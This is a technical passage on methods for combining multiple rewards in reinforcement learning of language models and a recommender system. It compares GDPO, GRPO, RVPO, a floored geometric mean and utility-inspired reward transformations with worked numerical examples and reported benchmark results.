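Scale invariance is a problem when a developer chose the rewards' units on purpose. Alibaba's MAI Team, which trained an agent to carry out tasks on a phone, objects to GDPO for this reason in *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026). GDPO divides each reward by its own spread, which changes the reward's effective weight and can reverse the order of two responses.

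For example, suppose a developer gives each attempt 1 for success and subtracts 0.1 times its cost, which ranges from 0 to 1. Any success then scores higher than any failure. Out of four attempts, three succeed, at costs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and one fails at a cost of 0.1. Normalizing success and cost separately cancels the factor of 0.1. The success with a cost of 0.9 then gets an advantage of −0.42 and the failure gets −0.16, so training discourages that success more than the failure.

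Applying the factor of 0.1 after normalization restores the intended order here, but the factor then multiplies a score whose unit changes from prompt to prompt. If half of 16 responses fail a check, each failure gets a normalized score of −1. If only one fails, it gets −3.87. Each failure therefore weighs more as the model improves and failures become rarer, whether or not the developer wants that.

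GRPO has a related problem that the Alibaba team set out to fix. Once every attempt succeeds, only the costs differ, and dividing by their small standard deviation blows the differences up to full size. The weight on cost cancels again. The team keeps the developer's sum but, for tasks the model usually completes, never divides by less than

√(p(1 − p)),

where p is the success rate at which training starts to reward efficiency. If p is 0.8, the floor is 0.4. Costs with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a weight of 0.1 then produce advantages with a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 1. This floor deliberately makes the units matter again, which is reasonable because success has a natural scale of 0 or 1.

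Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) encountered the problem of disappearing weights in their experiments for *RVPO*. They trained models to answer medical questions, and a judge model checked each answer against 5 to 17 pass-or-fail criteria. Essential criteria had a weight of 1 and optional ones 0.3, but GDPO's normalization removed the difference. In single runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, applying the weights after normalization instead of before raised GDPO's score at the end of training from 0.026 to 0.213.

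### Why a product fails on normalized rewards

GDPO also lets a high score on one reward offset a low score on another, as any sum does. Multiplying the rewards would normally discourage this, but normalized rewards average zero within each group, so some are negative unless all the responses tie. The table applies three rules to the normalized scores of the four responses above.

| Response | Quality score | Format score | Average (GDPO) | Product | Soft minimum (RVPO, k = 2) |
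|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.26 | −1 | 0.13 | −1.26 | −0.66 |
| B | 0.63 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| C | −0.63 | −1 | −0.82 | 0.63 | −0.85 |
| D | −1.26 | 1 | −0.13 | −1.26 | −0.92 |

The product gives the same grade to B, which is above average on both rewards, and C, which is below average on both. Nash's rule avoids such cases by considering only outcomes where every party gains, but a training algorithm has to grade every response it samples, including the bad ones.

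Exponentiating the scores first makes them all positive. As Montero and colleagues point out, the logarithm of the geometric mean of e^Z is the average of the Z scores, so in this sense GDPO already maximizes Nash welfare. But so does any method that maximizes a sum of scores. Exponentiating also means that balanced scores no longer give a higher product than unbalanced scores with the same sum, so scores of 2 and −2 tie with scores of 0 and 0.

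### RVPO's penalty on uneven responses

RVPO (Reward-Variance Policy Optimization) replaces GDPO's average with a soft minimum:

advantage = −(1/k) × log[(1/M) Σ exp(−kZ_j)],

where M is the number of rewards. When k is close to zero this is the average, and as k grows it approaches the lowest score. If the scores are close together, it is roughly

average − (k/2) × variance,

where the variance is between one response's scores on the different rewards. In the table, A drops from slightly positive to clearly negative because its good quality no longer makes up for its broken format. B hardly changes.

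RVPO uses the same normalized scores as GDPO, so multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it has no effect. As in GDPO, weights that a developer applies before normalization also have no effect.

Montero and colleagues tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health questions. The table gives average scores over five training runs, both at each run's best checkpoint and at the end of training. "Overall grade" means the judge gave each answer a single score instead of checking criteria separately.

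| Training reward | 3B: best | 3B: end | 7B: best | 7B: end | 14B: best | 14B: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (GRPO) | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| Overall grade (GRPO) | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| GDPO | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Lowest normalized score | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| RVPO | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

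GDPO's best scores were no higher than the plain weighted sum's at any size. The pass-or-fail criteria differed little in scale, so GDPO had little to correct, and it discarded the weights.

RVPO's main advantage is that its models got worse more slowly late in training. The methods differ much less at their best checkpoints, where the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.254 with RVPO and 0.242 with a single overall grade. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation between RVPO runs, which was 0.017. A developer who stops training at the best checkpoint would therefore gain less from RVPO than one who trains to the end.

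The setting k also has to be chosen carefully. Montero and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 2 during training. They chose this schedule from single runs of the 7-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark. The run with this schedule ended at 0.204, while one that raised k from 1 to 2 ended at zero. The results for the other two model sizes are more convincing because those runs reused the schedule unchanged.

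A rule that gives more weight to low scores can also give more weight to scoring errors. When Montero and colleagues replaced the judge's verdicts on one criterion with coin flips, taking the strict minimum gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, while RVPO gave it 1.2 times. HealthBench scores barely changed in either case.

In a test with only two rewards, one for calling software tools correctly and one for formatting the call, models trained with RVPO learned the format faster. But final accuracy was about the same for every method. RVPO and GDPO both reached 71.9% on the smaller model, and they reached 80.4% and 80.7%, respectively, on the larger one.

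### A geometric mean with a floor

Another way to make a product of rewards work is to subtract the lowest value in the group from each reward, so that none is negative. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, does this for a system that fills a shopping feed with products, videos, livestreams and advertisements. The system builds each list one item at a time and is trained with a version of GRPO, though it isn't a language model.

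For every request, the system samples 32 lists. Reward models score each list for clicks, orders, sales value and later repurchases. The method rescales every score to the range of the group and takes a weighted geometric mean:

S_v = (R_v − lowest R_v) / (highest R_v − lowest R_v),

reward = Π max(S_v, 0.0001)^(w_v),

where the weights w_v sum to 1. Without the floor of 0.0001, a list that came last on any objective would get zero overall.

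This reward is close to Nash's product with unequal bargaining powers, with the lowest sampled score as the disagreement point. Subtracting that score cancels any constant added to the scores. Dividing by the range isn't necessary for a product, whose ranking doesn't depend on units, but it keeps the floor at a fixed fraction of the range. Rescaling or shifting the scores therefore leaves the reward unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero.

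The choice between two lists can still depend on what else is in the sample. Suppose list X scores 8 for clicks and 3 for orders, list Y scores 6 and 4, and a third list scores 5 and 2. Measured from the lowest scores in the sample, X gains 3 and 1 and Y gains 1 and 2, so X has the higher product. If the third list had scored 0 for clicks instead of 5, X would gain 8 and 1 and Y would gain 6 and 2, so Y would have the higher product, even though the third list is the worst on both scores in either case. The disagreement point based on each party's least favourite answer had the same weakness, but here the disagreement point also changes at random with every sample.

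The choice of floor can change which list gets the higher reward. With four equal weights and a floor of 0.0001, a list that comes first on three objectives and last on the fourth gets 0.0001^(1/4) = 0.1, less than a list that scores 0.2 on everything. With a floor of 0.01, the first list would get 0.32, more than the second. The penalty for coming last is the same however narrow the margin. If all 32 lists have almost identical predicted sales, the lowest still loses 90% of the reward it would get for coming first on sales.

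Pass-or-fail rewards would constantly be at the floor. With equal weights, response B in the earlier example gets a reward of 0.87, while A, C and D get 0.01 or less. The model would learn almost nothing about the differences between those three.

In offline tests, the team compared the new lists with those of its existing system, using the reward models' scores.

| Training rule | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
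|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean with a floor | +8% | +31% | +29% |
| GRPO | +7% | +26% | +21% |
| GDPO | +15% | +25% | +11% |

The geometric mean did best on orders and sales value, and GDPO did best on clicks. The geometric mean's results on orders and sales value varied by about 6 percentage points from day to day, so its 5-point lead over GRPO on orders is weak evidence that it works better. These results are also predictions rather than real purchases. In a live test, sales value per user rose by 2.63%, but the new system replaced the whole process for assembling the feed, so the test doesn't show how much the geometric mean contributed.

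### Bending each reward before adding

A developer can also keep the sum and change the shape of each reward, so that improving a low score counts for more than improving a high one. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took the idea from the Inada conditions. Economists use these conditions to describe a person for whom the first piece of bread is worth a great deal and each further piece less. With the settings they chose, the transformation is

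T(r) = log(r − τ + 1) if r > τ,

T(r) = β(r − τ) if r ≤ τ,

where τ is the lowest satisfactory reward and β sets the penalty for falling short. The general version replaces the logarithm with the family of functions that FairGrad uses.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and transformed only the harmlessness reward, with τ = 0 and β = 2. A larger Gemma model compared the trained model's outputs with those of a model trained on the sum of the untransformed rewards. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformed reward won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

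The steeper penalty seems to matter more than the logarithm. Without the logarithm, the model won 65% of the untied comparisons for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness, nearly as good overall as with it. With the logarithm but with β set to 1, the model avoided answering questions, and its win rate for helpfulness fell to 7%. The only baseline was an equally weighted sum, so a sum that gave harmlessness more weight might have achieved some of the same gain.

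Shifting or rescaling the rewards changes this transformation's effect unless the developer adjusts its settings to match. With τ = 0, harmlessness rewards of −1 for a harmful response and 3 for a harmless one become −2 and 1.39, a gap of 3.39. Adding an arbitrary constant, such as 2, to every reward leaves a Bradley-Terry model's predictions unchanged, but the transformed rewards become 0.69 and 1.79, and the gap between the two responses shrinks to 1.10.

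Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a threshold that moves with the reward. They replace each reward with

log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is a reference reward for the same prompt, so σ(r − r_ref) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the response beats the reference. Adding the transformed rewards is the same as multiplying these probabilities, so the method maximizes a product that can never involve a negative number. If the judgments are independent, the product is the probability that the response beats the reference on every objective.

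For example, a response that is 2 above the reference for helpfulness and 1 below it for harmlessness has a higher sum than one that is 0.3 above on both. But the first response's probabilities are 0.88 and 0.27, which multiply to 0.24, while the second's multiply to 0.33. Wang and colleagues found that the transformation substantially improved on the untransformed sum when they trained models to be both helpful and harmless.

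A constant added to the reward cancels as long as the reference comes from the same reward model, but the scale doesn't. Far below the reference, log σ(x) is almost equal to x, so the method compares poor responses by something close to a plain sum. Suppose one response is 1 below the reference for helpfulness and 3 below for harmlessness, and another is 2.5 and 1 below. The products of their sigmoids are 0.013 and 0.020, which favours the second. If the helpfulness annotators had been more consistent and the fitted helpfulness rewards twice as large, the products would be 0.0057 and 0.0018, which favours the first.
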